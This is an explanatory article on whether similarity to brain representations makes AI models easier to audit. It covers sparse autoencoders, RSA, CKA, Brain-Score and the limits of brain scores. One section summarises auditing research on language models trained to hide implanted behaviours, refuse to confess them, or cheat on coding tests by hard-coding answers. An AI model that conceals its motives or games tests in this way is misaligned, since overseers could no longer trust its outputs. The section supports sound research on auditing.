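# Does similarity to human brain representations make a model easier to audit?

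## Why might a brain-like model be easier to inspect?

Brain similarity is the degree to which activity inside an AI model matches the activity recorded in a brain when both receive the same images or sentences. Neuroscientists first measured it because they wanted good models of the brain. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and what they learn is stored in numbers that nobody can simply read. Some people who work on AI safety have since become interested in brain similarity because a network that resembled a brain internally might be easier to understand, and so easier to check for faults before it does harm.

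Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from models that process images, but safety worries are mostly about language models, which power chatbots and AI agents.

### Inside an image model

DINOv2, an image model that Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because several research groups have studied its internal workings. It was trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and other programs use it to recognise objects, estimate depth or trace outlines. DINOv2 cuts a picture into small square patches, typically 256, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer of the mid-sized version, every patch has a list of 768 numbers. Each position in the list is a unit, a single artificial neuron. The model's representation of a picture is the pattern of activity the picture produces across the units.

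A feature is a direction in this activity that responds to some property of the input. A direction gives each unit a weight, such as a large positive weight for unit 12 and a small negative one for unit 300, and these weights are used to add up the units' activity. If the weighted sum is high whenever a patch shows a rabbit's ear and low otherwise, the direction is a rabbit-ear feature. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports separate DINOv2 features for a rabbit's ears, face and paws, and another for the shadows of dogs. A feature can use a single unit, but Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that DINOv2's features tend to be spread over many.

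An inspector cannot just go through the units one by one, because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. In the classic example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images that strongly activated the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which showed that it was not detecting some subtle property common to all three. Elsewhere in the network, one layer has a clean car detector, a unit that responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs.

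Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has units, so single units respond to unrelated things. This is possible because a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still separate the two. Elhage, Hume and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by giving a small network 40 units and 100 features to represent. Once each feature was rare enough in the data, the network represented more features than it had units, and more of the units responded to a mixture of features.

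The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small additional network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols,

$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $a$ is the list of 768 numbers for one patch, each $d_i$ is a feature direction in the dictionary, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sum comes close to $a$, under the condition that nearly every $z_i$ is zero. Fel and colleagues gave DINOv2 a dictionary of 32,000 features and allowed eight per patch. Someone who wants to know what the model has registered at one spot can then look at eight items, each with a fair chance of meaning one thing, in place of 768 numbers that mostly do not.

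SAEs separate features that are mixed in a single unit. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations and got a separate feature for each curve. A leftover "double curve" feature also appeared, but it weakened as Gorton required more sparsity. The same SAE also produced curve features at orientations that no single unit covered.

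An SAE's dictionary depends on how researchers build it as well as on the model. Researchers choose its size, for example. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used 7,680 features in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, while Fel and colleagues used 32,000 for the same version of DINOv2. Ordinary SAEs also yield different features when researchers train them twice on the same model, so Fel and colleagues used a more stable variety. Their dictionary accounts for a little over 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activity, and an inspector who reads only the dictionary misses the rest. Fel and colleagues also suspect that some concepts are bounded regions of the activity space rather than directions. If so, the definition of a feature used here is an approximation.

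### Recordings from brains

The model is compared with recordings from the cortex. Visual signals first reach the cortex at V1, at the back of the head, where neurons respond to simple features such as an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. The signals then pass through V2 to V4, where many neurons respond to curves, colours and textures, and on to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in IT respond to complex shapes, faces and whole objects, and still do so, within limits, when the object moves or changes size. Image models show a roughly similar progression. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1 and dog-head detectors in the later ones.

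Much of the best data on this pathway comes from macaques, whose visual system is similar to ours. Researchers implant arrays of fine electrodes, each of which records the spikes of one neuron or a few neighbours with millisecond precision, but an array spans only a few millimetres of cortex. In people, surgeons place electrodes inside the skull only for medical reasons, such as locating the source of epileptic seizures. Most human data therefore comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the rise in blood oxygen that follows neural activity by some seconds. fMRI covers the whole brain, but its smallest unit of volume, the voxel, is usually two or three millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Because each voxel's signal mixes the activity of so many neurons, a model that predicts voxels well may have little in common with the individual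 neurons inside them.

The human language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people, that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of meaningless words, whether the person reads or listens. Researchers can't study this network in macaques, as they can with vision, so comparisons between language models and brains rely heavily on fMRI. As a result, the brain data is blurrier for language models, which raise the most safety concern, than for vision models.

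### What an auditor does with the internals

To audit a model is to examine it for unwanted knowledge, aims or behaviour. Auditing is part of what *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) calls assurance or oversight, the ability to verify that AI systems work as intended. Much of an audit needs no access to the model's internals, because the auditor can question the model and read its answers and written reasoning. This approach may reveal less in future because, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps.

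An auditor who opens the model up has two different jobs. One is to work out what a given feature responds to, and researchers can score how well people do this. Colin and colleagues showed participants nine pictures that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image that activates it even more. The participants then either clicked on the spot in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in their own words. Feature interpretability, in this sense, is how well a person who has seen such evidence can predict or describe what activates the feature.

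The other job is to find a harmful feature that nobody has pointed out. At one minute per feature, reading through a dictionary of 32,000 would take more than 500 hours. Even then, someone could understand a feature perfectly and overlook the harm, which often depends on how the model uses the feature. For example, a feature for rulers is unimportant in a program that sorts holiday photographs but alarming in one that diagnoses skin cancer, because doctors tend to put a ruler next to moles that already worry them.

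SAEs look better suited to open-ended search than to detecting a known concept. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) observed that the disappointing results came from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. Across 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier using SAE features did no better than one using the model's raw activity. The encouraging results came from open questions, such as which concepts a language model represents while it adds 36 and 59. For such questions, an SAE supplies a list of candidate features, and another language model can draft a label for each. The auditor still has to decide which features are suspicious. The click-and-describe experiments test whether participants understand a feature, but not whether they can find one worth investigating, because the experimenters pick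 the features.

### From similarity to successful audits

Researchers who make models more human-like often mention interpretability among the expected benefits. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, retrained image models to agree with people about which of three pictures is the odd one out, and concluded that the work paves the way to more "robust, interpretable, and human-aligned" AI. Their experiments measured agreement with people, generalisation and robustness, but not interpretability. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, describe the reasoning behind this expectation as a common assumption that alignment with human perception should produce more human-like features, which should be easier to interpret. They write that direct evidence for this assumption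 "remains scarce".

Both papers deal with human-similarity alignment, the match between a model's distances among items and people's judgments of how alike the items are. That is a fact about behaviour. The argument from brain recordings has the same shape, but it starts further back, and for the purposes of oversight it has to reach further too:

1. Brain-like representations contain human-like features.
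2. People can read human-like features.
3. Readable features make audits succeed more often.

Any one of these could be false while the other two are true.

A model with brain-like representations may still have features that are not human-like. A similarity score summarizes a match over many stimuli and units, so a model could score well because of the activity it shares with the brain and still contain much that it doesn't share. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2 estimates depth from three families of cues that fit what neuroscientists know about vision. To classify objects, however, it relies on "Elsewhere" features, which are active all over a picture except on the object itself. Whether anything in IT cortex works this way is an open question. If nothing does, a high brain score would not rule out features that are foreign to us, even if people could easily interpret the depth features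 and audits benefited from every feature that people can interpret.

Human-like features might also be hard to read. People can't introspect on what their own V4 neurons respond to, and neuroscientists had to find out with electrodes. Olah and colleagues describe a possible example in InceptionV1, where some units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some neuroscientists have suggested that brains may contain the same thing. If so, the feature is human-like, yet it at first confused researchers who had spent thousands of hours studying units. It turned out to be simple once someone worked it out, so brain similarity might still help with inspection, though more slowly than hoped.

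The evidence is divided on whether readable features lead to better audits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers evidence that they can. It describes a method that turns a language model's activity into plain sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild. Anthropic tried the method on a model that it had deliberately given a hidden motive. Auditors with the descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with fewer than 3% for auditors without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. This suggests that legible internals can help, although the test used one artificial target and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. The method is also an alternative to brain similarity,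 because it translates the model's activity without making it more like a brain's.

AuditBench (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is evidence against the link. It is a collection of 56 language models, each of which has one of 14 implanted behaviours and was trained not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of several tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts. SAEs added little on any type of model. One of the models cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE brought up a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This label was readable and close to the actual behaviour, but the agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

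The auditors here were AI agents running on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human expert might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also varied the tools, not the readability of the features, so their results don't rule out that a model with clearer features would be easier to audit. SAEs did help in some cases. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could follow up on SAE features about governance and regulation. With either of two automated prompting tools, which don't use the model's internals, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

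## How is a model's similarity to the brain measured?

Researchers record how a model and a brain respond to the same images or sentences, then compare the two sets of recordings. The comparison is difficult because there is no known pairing between the model's units and the recording sites in the brain. DINOv2, for example, has 768 units for every patch of a picture, while an electrode array may pick up a hundred or so sites in IT cortex. Some methods avoid the need for a pairing by comparing how similar the responses to different images are within each system. Others fit a formula that predicts each site's response from a mixture of the model's units.

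### Comparing distances between images

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares a brain and a model using the distances between activity patterns within each, instead of the patterns themselves. Researchers record how both systems respond to the same stimuli. For each system, they then measure the distance between the responses to each pair of stimuli, which gives one table of distances for the brain and one for the model. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

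Here is an invented example with four images, three recording sites and a model with four units.

| Image | Activity at the brain's 3 sites | Activity of the model's 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Car | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Bus | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

A common choice of distance is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns. It is 0 when the patterns rise and fall together, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. Take the dog and the bus in the brain. Subtracting the average of 2 from each pattern leaves (1, 0, −1) for the dog and (−1, 1, 0) for the bus. Multiplying these site by site and adding up gives −1, and dividing by the patterns' lengths (√2 times √2) gives a correlation of −0.5. The distance is therefore 1.5. Four images make six pairs:

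| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 2 | 2 |
| Dog and bus | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cat and bus | 2 | 2 |
| Car and bus | 0.5 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns of distances is 0.76, which is the RSA score. In both systems, the dog is far from the car and the cat is far from the bus. The systems differ in how distance reflects category. In the brain, the dog is much closer to the cat than to the bus, while in the model it is equally close to both. The calculation doesn't require matching units to sites, or even having the same number of each.

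This made it possible to compare species. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) used the same 92 images with two monkeys and four people. The monkey data came from electrodes in 674 IT neurons, and the human data from fMRI of 316 voxels. Neurons can't be matched one to one between two brains, if only because no two brains have the same number, but each species' data can be turned into a table comparing responses to the same 4,186 pairs of images. The tables matched closely. In both, animals and people formed one cluster and inanimate objects another, with faces in an especially tight group. The species agreed least on an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two images that the human participants had described as ambiguous.

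A close relative of RSA is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks with one another. They showed that it can find the corresponding layers in networks that started training from different random numbers. Let $X$ be a table of one system's activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and $Y$ the same for the other system. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

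$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top of the fraction looks like a comparison of units with units, since $Y^{\top}X$ multiplies every column of one table with every column of the other. But Kornblith and colleagues point out that it equals a comparison of images with images. Multiply $X$ by its own transpose and the result, $XX^{\top}$, is a table of how similar each pair of images is in the first system. $YY^{\top}$ is the same for the second. The top of the fraction multiplies these two tables cell by cell and adds up the products, and the bottom rescales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1.

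CKA therefore compares tables of similarities in the way that RSA compares tables of distances. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to RSA on "whitened" distance tables. Whitening corrects for dependence between the entries in a distance table. For example, noise in the recording for the dog affects the dog–cat, dog–car and dog–bus distances together.

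The two measures still give different numbers. For the four invented images, linear CKA is 16/√(40 × 8), or 0.89, compared with 0.76 for RSA. One reason is that CKA also includes each image's similarity to itself, and the two systems match exactly on those entries. A CKA of 0.89 in one paper is therefore not evidence of a closer match than an RSA score of 0.76 in another.

### Predicting the recordings

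Neural predictivity is a more direct test. It measures how well a fitted combination of model units predicts what a recording site will do when the animal sees a new picture. Researchers often use ridge regression, which finds a weight for every unit by minimising

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the site's average response to image $i$, $x_i$ is the list of unit activities for that image, and $w$ is the list of weights. The first term is the prediction error. The second term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each recording site gets its own weights.

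Without the penalty, some mixture of the 768 units would almost always reproduce the responses to 500 images exactly, even if those responses were random numbers, so a perfect fit wouldn't be evidence of similarity. Kornblith and colleagues proved a general version of this. They showed that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear remixing of the units gives the same result for any two representations that have at least as many independent units as there are images. Researchers therefore fit the weights on one set of images, predict the responses to a held-out set, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

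*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of benchmarks of the same name that use this method. Two macaques looked at 2,560 grey images, each with one object, such as a face, chair or plane, pasted onto a natural background. Each image was shown about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. Electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, and the data for each image was the average firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. Instead of ridge regression, Schrimpf and colleagues used partial least squares, which first reduces the model's activity to 25 combinations of units. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019), which later described the method, reports that 90% of images were used for fitting and 10% for testing, repeated ten times.

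The score for a brain area is the median correlation across its sites. Schrimpf and colleagues tried several layers of each model and reported the one that predicted the area best. A good IT score therefore means that one layer can be used to predict about half of the sites at least that well. It puts almost no constraint on the model's other layers or on how poorly the worst-predicted sites are predicted.

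Schrimpf and colleagues note that other researchers have made different choices, using other versions of linear regression or comparing tables of distances, as in RSA.

### Correcting for noise

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every recorded value. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could achieve on a set of recordings. Researchers calculate it by splitting the repeated showings of each image into two halves, averaging the responses in each half, and correlating the two sets of averages.

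Suppose that for one site the halves correlate at 0.60. Each half contains only half the data, so the full average is more reliable than this. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown correction, estimates its reliability as

$$\frac{2 \times 0.60}{1 + 0.60} = 0.75$$

A perfect prediction would correlate with these recordings at about √0.75, or 0.87, because the recordings still contain noise. If the model's predictions correlate with them at 0.52, the noise-corrected score is 0.52/0.87, or 0.60. Squaring this gives 0.36, the share of the site's repeatable variation that the model explains.

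Not everyone uses the same correction. A sample result on Brain-Score's code page has a raw correlation of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076. The final score is (0.225/0.816)², so the calculation divides by the reliability rather than its square root. For the invented site, that rule would give (0.52/0.75)², or 0.48. The same fit could therefore be reported as 0.60, 0.48 or 0.36, each "corrected for noise".

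Researchers also disagree about what the ceiling should be. Repeated showings reveal only the noise within one animal. A second monkey's neurons wouldn't predict the site perfectly either, because brains differ, so it seems harsh to expect a model to predict it better than another monkey does. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) want researchers to report how well one brain predicts another next to every model's score. This figure is typically lower than the noise ceiling, so models look better against it. On common IT benchmarks, including the recordings that Brain-Score uses, Feather and colleagues put models at about 90% of the consistency between animals, which they take as a sign that the field needs harder tests. Schrimpf and colleagues considered such a ceiling in 2018 but judged it impossible to estimate directly when most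 experiments record from only two monkeys.

### What goes into Brain-Score

Brain-Score started as the plain average of neural predictivity in V4, neural predictivity in IT, and a behavioural score. For the behavioural score, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second and then picked which of two objects was in it. A model scores high on this part if it makes mistakes on the same images as people and picks the same wrong alternatives, so a model that never made a mistake would lose points.

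Schrimpf and colleagues listed 25 models, among them these four:

| Model | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| CORnet-S | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 |
| VGG-19 | 0.672 | 0.566 | 0.338 | 0.525 |
| AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |
| *Noise ceiling* | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.497 | |

DenseNet-169 had the highest overall score, while VGG-19 predicted V4 best but finished 17th overall. Neural scores differ little between models. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, is only 0.017 behind DenseNet-169 on IT. It is 0.133 behind on behaviour, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap between their overall scores. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found the same imbalance in later Brain-Score data, where behaviour dominates the total if the scores are simply averaged.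 The separate neural scores are therefore more relevant than the overall score to anyone interested in a model's internals, but they differ much less between models.

The score's components have changed several times. In 2019 Kubilius and colleagues added a fourth component to the average, the time when activity in IT first reveals which object the monkey is looking at. CORnet-S, which sends activity through most of its areas several times to roughly imitate loops in the cortex, became the top-scoring model. The same group had built both CORnet-S and the benchmark, and had used the benchmark to guide the model's design.

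Brain-Score has been open to models and data from other laboratories since 2018. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, require submitters to commit in advance to which of a model's layers stands for which brain area. Every benchmark had equal weight in the total score, so a brain area with more benchmarks counted for more. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that averaging within each area first, and then across areas, might correct this.

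The vision side now has separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT, a neural score that summarises the areas, a behavioural score and an overall average, according to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026). The platform also hosts "engineering" benchmarks, which test performance on computer-vision tasks rather than biological similarity. Some of the data is private so that developers can't tune a model to all of it. The public data for V4 and IT is still the 2018 set, with 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. For V1 and V2, BERG's *brainscore_vision*, a guide to software that simulates neural recordings, lists 102 and 103 neurons respectively, recorded while monkeys looked at patches of synthetic texture. A model's V2 and IT scores are therefore based on different kinds of picture as well as different brain areas.

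Brain-Score 2.0 added language benchmarks. MIT Quest, a research programme that helps run the platform, describes dozens of datasets across vision and language on its *Brain-Score* page. The language benchmarks include fMRI and electrode recordings from people reading or hearing sentences or stories, as well as the time readers spend on each word. As with vision, researchers fit weights from a language model's units to each voxel or electrode, then test them on held-out text. But a language score and a vision score measure different things, since the data come from different species, instruments and brain areas.

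First place in the ranking means little. The top seven of the 25 models in the 2018 list were within 0.009 of one another, so a new dataset or a different way of averaging can reorder them. The number of candidates has also grown. In *scaling brain models*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared more than 600 vision models on eight datasets of brain recordings. A large difference in neural score, such as that between a trained and an untrained network, is more informative than a place in the ranking.

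### Judgments of similarity

Much of the research on readable features relies on people's judgments about which images are alike, rather than on brain data. This is human-similarity alignment, but researchers often use the word "alignment" for both this and a match with brain recordings.

The best-known source of human similarity judgments is THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object assembled by Martin Hebart and colleagues. Participants see three objects and pick the odd one out. To get a model's answer, researchers find which two of its representations of the pictures are closest, often by the angle between the activity patterns, and treat the third picture as the odd one out. The model's score is the share of triplets on which it agrees with people. Guessing would score one third, and perfect agreement is impossible because people give the same answer as one another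 only about two thirds of the time.

Asked to pick the odd one out of a dog, a cat and a bus, nearly everyone would pick the bus. In the invented model from earlier, the dog is at a distance of 1 from both the cat and the bus, so these distances don't determine whether the cat or the bus is the odd one out.

Three objects drawn at random from THINGS usually have little in common, so the answers mostly reflect broad distinctions, such as living or man-made, food or tool. This makes THINGS a coarse-grained measure. NIGHTS, released in 2023 alongside the image-similarity measure DreamSim, is fine-grained. It has about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images, and for each one participants decide which of two images looks more like the third. All three usually show the same kind of thing and differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. NIGHTS includes only triplets on which every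 participant agreed, so a model could in principle score 100%, and guessing would score 50%. A model that separates animals from vehicles perfectly would do well on THINGS but might still do poorly at judging which of two photographs of a terrier is closer to a third.

Both datasets record people's choices rather than brain activity. A choice comes at the end of a long process that involves memory, the names of things and a decision about what "similar" means, and it does not show which neurons took part. Two systems can make the same choices with very different internals. Behavioural and neural similarity do tend to go together: across the models that Schrimpf and colleagues tested in 2018, behavioural scores correlated with IT scores at 0.86 and with V4 scores at 0.66. But the behaviour came from an object-recognition task, and the models ranged from very weak to strong, which makes a high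 correlation easier to get. An experiment that finds clearer features in models with high THINGS scores would be evidence about models that agree with people. It would take a separate test to find out whether the same is true of models that resemble brains.

### What each measure ignores

A similarity score can miss some differences between two systems, such as a rotation of their activity. Suppose unit A responds only to dogs and unit B only to cars. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees gives one unit that responds to both and another that goes up for dogs and down for cars. All the straight-line distances between images stay the same, but a person might find the new units much harder to interpret. A score can also miss scaling, which multiplies all of the activity by the same number. A model may also have unmatched units, which respond to something no recorded neuron responds to. Neural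 predictivity largely misses them, but reverse predictivity, which predicts the model's units from the neurons, can find them.

| Measure | Rotation | Scaling | Unmatched model units |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Ignored with straight-line distances, but not entirely with 1 minus correlation | Ignored | Not ignored, because they change the distances |
| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Not ignored, especially if their activity varies a lot |
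| Neural predictivity | Ignored | Ignored, if researchers readjust the ridge penalty | Mostly ignored, because the fit can give them weights near zero |
| THINGS and NIGHTS, using angles between patterns | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored unless they change which images are closest |

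## What does a high brain score establish?

If DINOv2's units predict recordings from IT cortex almost as well as noise in the recordings allows, some combination of those units tracks the recorded responses to the test images. The argument for auditing also depends on the model and the brain sharing features, and a high score supports that only if networks with different features would have scored lower. Researchers have tested whether they would by scoring untrained networks, and by replacing the brain in the comparison with networks whose workings they already know.

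### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same layers and connections as the trained model, but its weights are random. Its brain score shows how much of the trained model's score comes from the architecture and the scoring method alone.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine image-recognition networks with fMRI recordings from 24 people, who looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. They used RSA and tested each network in a trained and an untrained version. They also tested each version before and after fitting it to the brain. To fit a network, they reduced each layer to the 100 combinations of units that varied most across a separate set of photographs, then gave each combination a weight so that the distances between pictures came closer to those in human IT. They tested the result on people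 and pictures that they had left out of the fitting. On average, the networks explained these shares of the variance that any model could explain:

| | Features as they are | Features reweighted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | about 0.2 | 0.48 |

An untrained network with reweighted features does about as well as a trained one without reweighting. An auditor therefore can't tell from a score of 0.2 on this scale whether the model has learned anything, but can from a score of 0.48, because reweighting never brought the random networks' average score close to that.

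Even the high score doesn't identify a particular kind of network. After training and fitting, the nine networks differed from one another no more than the human participants did. Their depth ranged from 25 to 825 processing steps and their error rates at naming objects from 4.9% to 20.9%, but neither was related to how well they matched inferior temporal cortex (IT).

Storrs and colleagues conclude that training gives networks many of the right features in the wrong proportions. Suppose two networks both detect edges at every angle, but one devotes most of its units to vertical edges. The distances between pictures will differ greatly between the two networks until someone reduces the weight on vertical edges. This conclusion gives reasonable support to the idea that models and brains share features, but the high score comes from a reweighted copy that nobody will deploy. The auditor has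 to inspect the original network, which explains only about a fifth of the explainable variance.

Fitting is also flexible enough to make the same nine networks match V1, even though the distances between the 62 pictures are quite different in V1 and IT. One person's table of distances for IT correlated at 0.38 with the group average for IT but at only 0.16 with the average for V1. The fitted networks matched both areas well by relying more on early layers for V1 and later ones for IT. Without fitting, there was no sign that later layers matched IT better than V1. In this dataset, the familiar correspondence between the order of a network's layers and the order of brain areas appeared only after reweighting.

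### How many dimensions the brain data can test

A model can have thousands of units, but the recordings may test only a small part of what those units represent. When Storrs and colleagues varied how many combinations of units they kept from each layer of one network, MobileNet, the match with IT rose steeply between one and ten combinations and levelled off by 50. The match could hardly have kept rising much beyond that, because they used 62 pictures and the differences among 62 points span at most 61 dimensions. A score that depends on a few dozen dimensions leaves most of DINOv2's 32,000 dictionary features untested, including any rare feature an auditor would want to find.

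Even within the part that the data test, two models can get the same score in different ways. For example, the voxels in a brain area might show a large overall rise for high-contrast pictures and a smaller pattern that separates curved shapes from straight ones. A model that captures only the contrast will predict the voxels nearly as well as a model that captures both.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found something like this in real recordings. They used fMRI data from areas V1 to V4 in eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times. They split the repeated showings in half and predicted one half of a person's data from the other. The patterns they could predict however they split the data became the reference for that person's brain. Three of these patterns carried 89% of the total weight. They then predicted the same brain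 from another person's brain or from a model, and measured how much of each reference pattern the prediction contained, which they call a recovery profile.

They tested four architectures, each with trained and random weights. In 29 cases, the trained and random versions of an architecture predicted a brain area with accuracies within 0.01 of each other. Their recovery profiles still differed by 0.149 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained network usually recovered more. When two human brains predicted a third equally well, their profiles rarely differed by more than 0.035. The profiles of the trained and random networks differed by more than that in 23 of the 29 cases.

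A random network can match a trained one on accuracy and still miss patterns that other people's brains share. The pairwise comparison used only one set of random weights per architecture, but the trained networks also did better in a separate comparison that averaged four sets. The study stops at V4, so it doesn't show whether the same happens in IT. Nakamura and colleagues don't try to name the patterns, so a good profile doesn't yet provide a readable feature.

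Scores for individual brain areas also don't establish whether a model reproduces the relationships between areas. According to Nakamura and colleagues, *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) showed that models with similar scores in each area can differ in this respect.

### Would the right model win?

Nobody knows which model of a real brain is correct, so nobody can check whether a scoring method picks the correct one. In *System identification of neural systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung avoided this problem by replacing the brain with an artificial network. They recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers and tested which of six candidate networks predicted those units best. One candidate had the same architecture as the recorded network, usually with different starting weights. The recordings had no noise and covered far more units than electrodes can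 record, so this candidate should have won easily.

Linear regression gave the correct architecture the highest score for most layers, but it scored a wrong one higher for several layers of three of the targets. Some layers of ResNet-18, which passes activity straight from input to output, scored as most similar to CORnet-S, which contains loops. A neuroscientist with those scores would have concluded that the target contained loops. CKA always gave the correct architecture the highest score, although some wrong candidates came close.

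Han and colleagues made the test harder by removing the target's exact architecture from the candidates and trying to identify only its general type. They compared 12 convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, with 14 transformers, which let distant patches influence one another directly, as DINOv2 does. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily. With regression, the scores did not differ significantly between the groups for six layers of one convolutional target.

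This is a bigger problem for neuroscientists, who want to know how the brain is wired, than for auditors, who mostly want to know what a model's features are. Two differently wired networks could learn the same features. But a high score can't establish that a model computes its answers the way the brain does, so an auditor can't assume that the circuits neuroscientists know about in IT will also be in the model.

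Similarity judgments have the same weakness. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS, then generated artificial choices from each model and tested whether the scoring identified the model that produced them. The best-fitting model was sometimes not the one that had generated the choices.

The choice of measure can also change how models compare. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, created 1,500 artificial stimuli that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and colour. An artificial "brain" represented all five properties. One model kept only the two positions, and another kept only size, rotation and colour. Canonical correlation analysis, which here used only the best-matching direction in each system, gave both models 0.99, the same as a model that kept everything.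 RSA gave them 0.57 and 0.72, against 0.97 for the complete model. Neither measure indicates which properties are missing. When Kamitani added a different constant offset to the brain data from each recording session, as might happen with a real scanner, an RSA score also fell from 1.00 to 0.29.

### Confounds in language scores

Much of the excitement about brain-like language models goes back to *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), in which Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues scored 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word, scored highest, and on one dataset it explained all the variance not due to noise. Untrained models also did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took the results as evidence that the brain is also built to predict upcoming words, and that the transformer architecture might be somewhat brain-like.

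Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues traced much of this to how the earlier study split its data (*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, 2024). In the main dataset, people in a scanner read short passages, one sentence at a time. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the fitting set. fMRI signals change slowly, and nearby sentences produce similar recordings partly for reasons unrelated to language. A model can therefore score higher just by giving neighbouring sentences similar representations.

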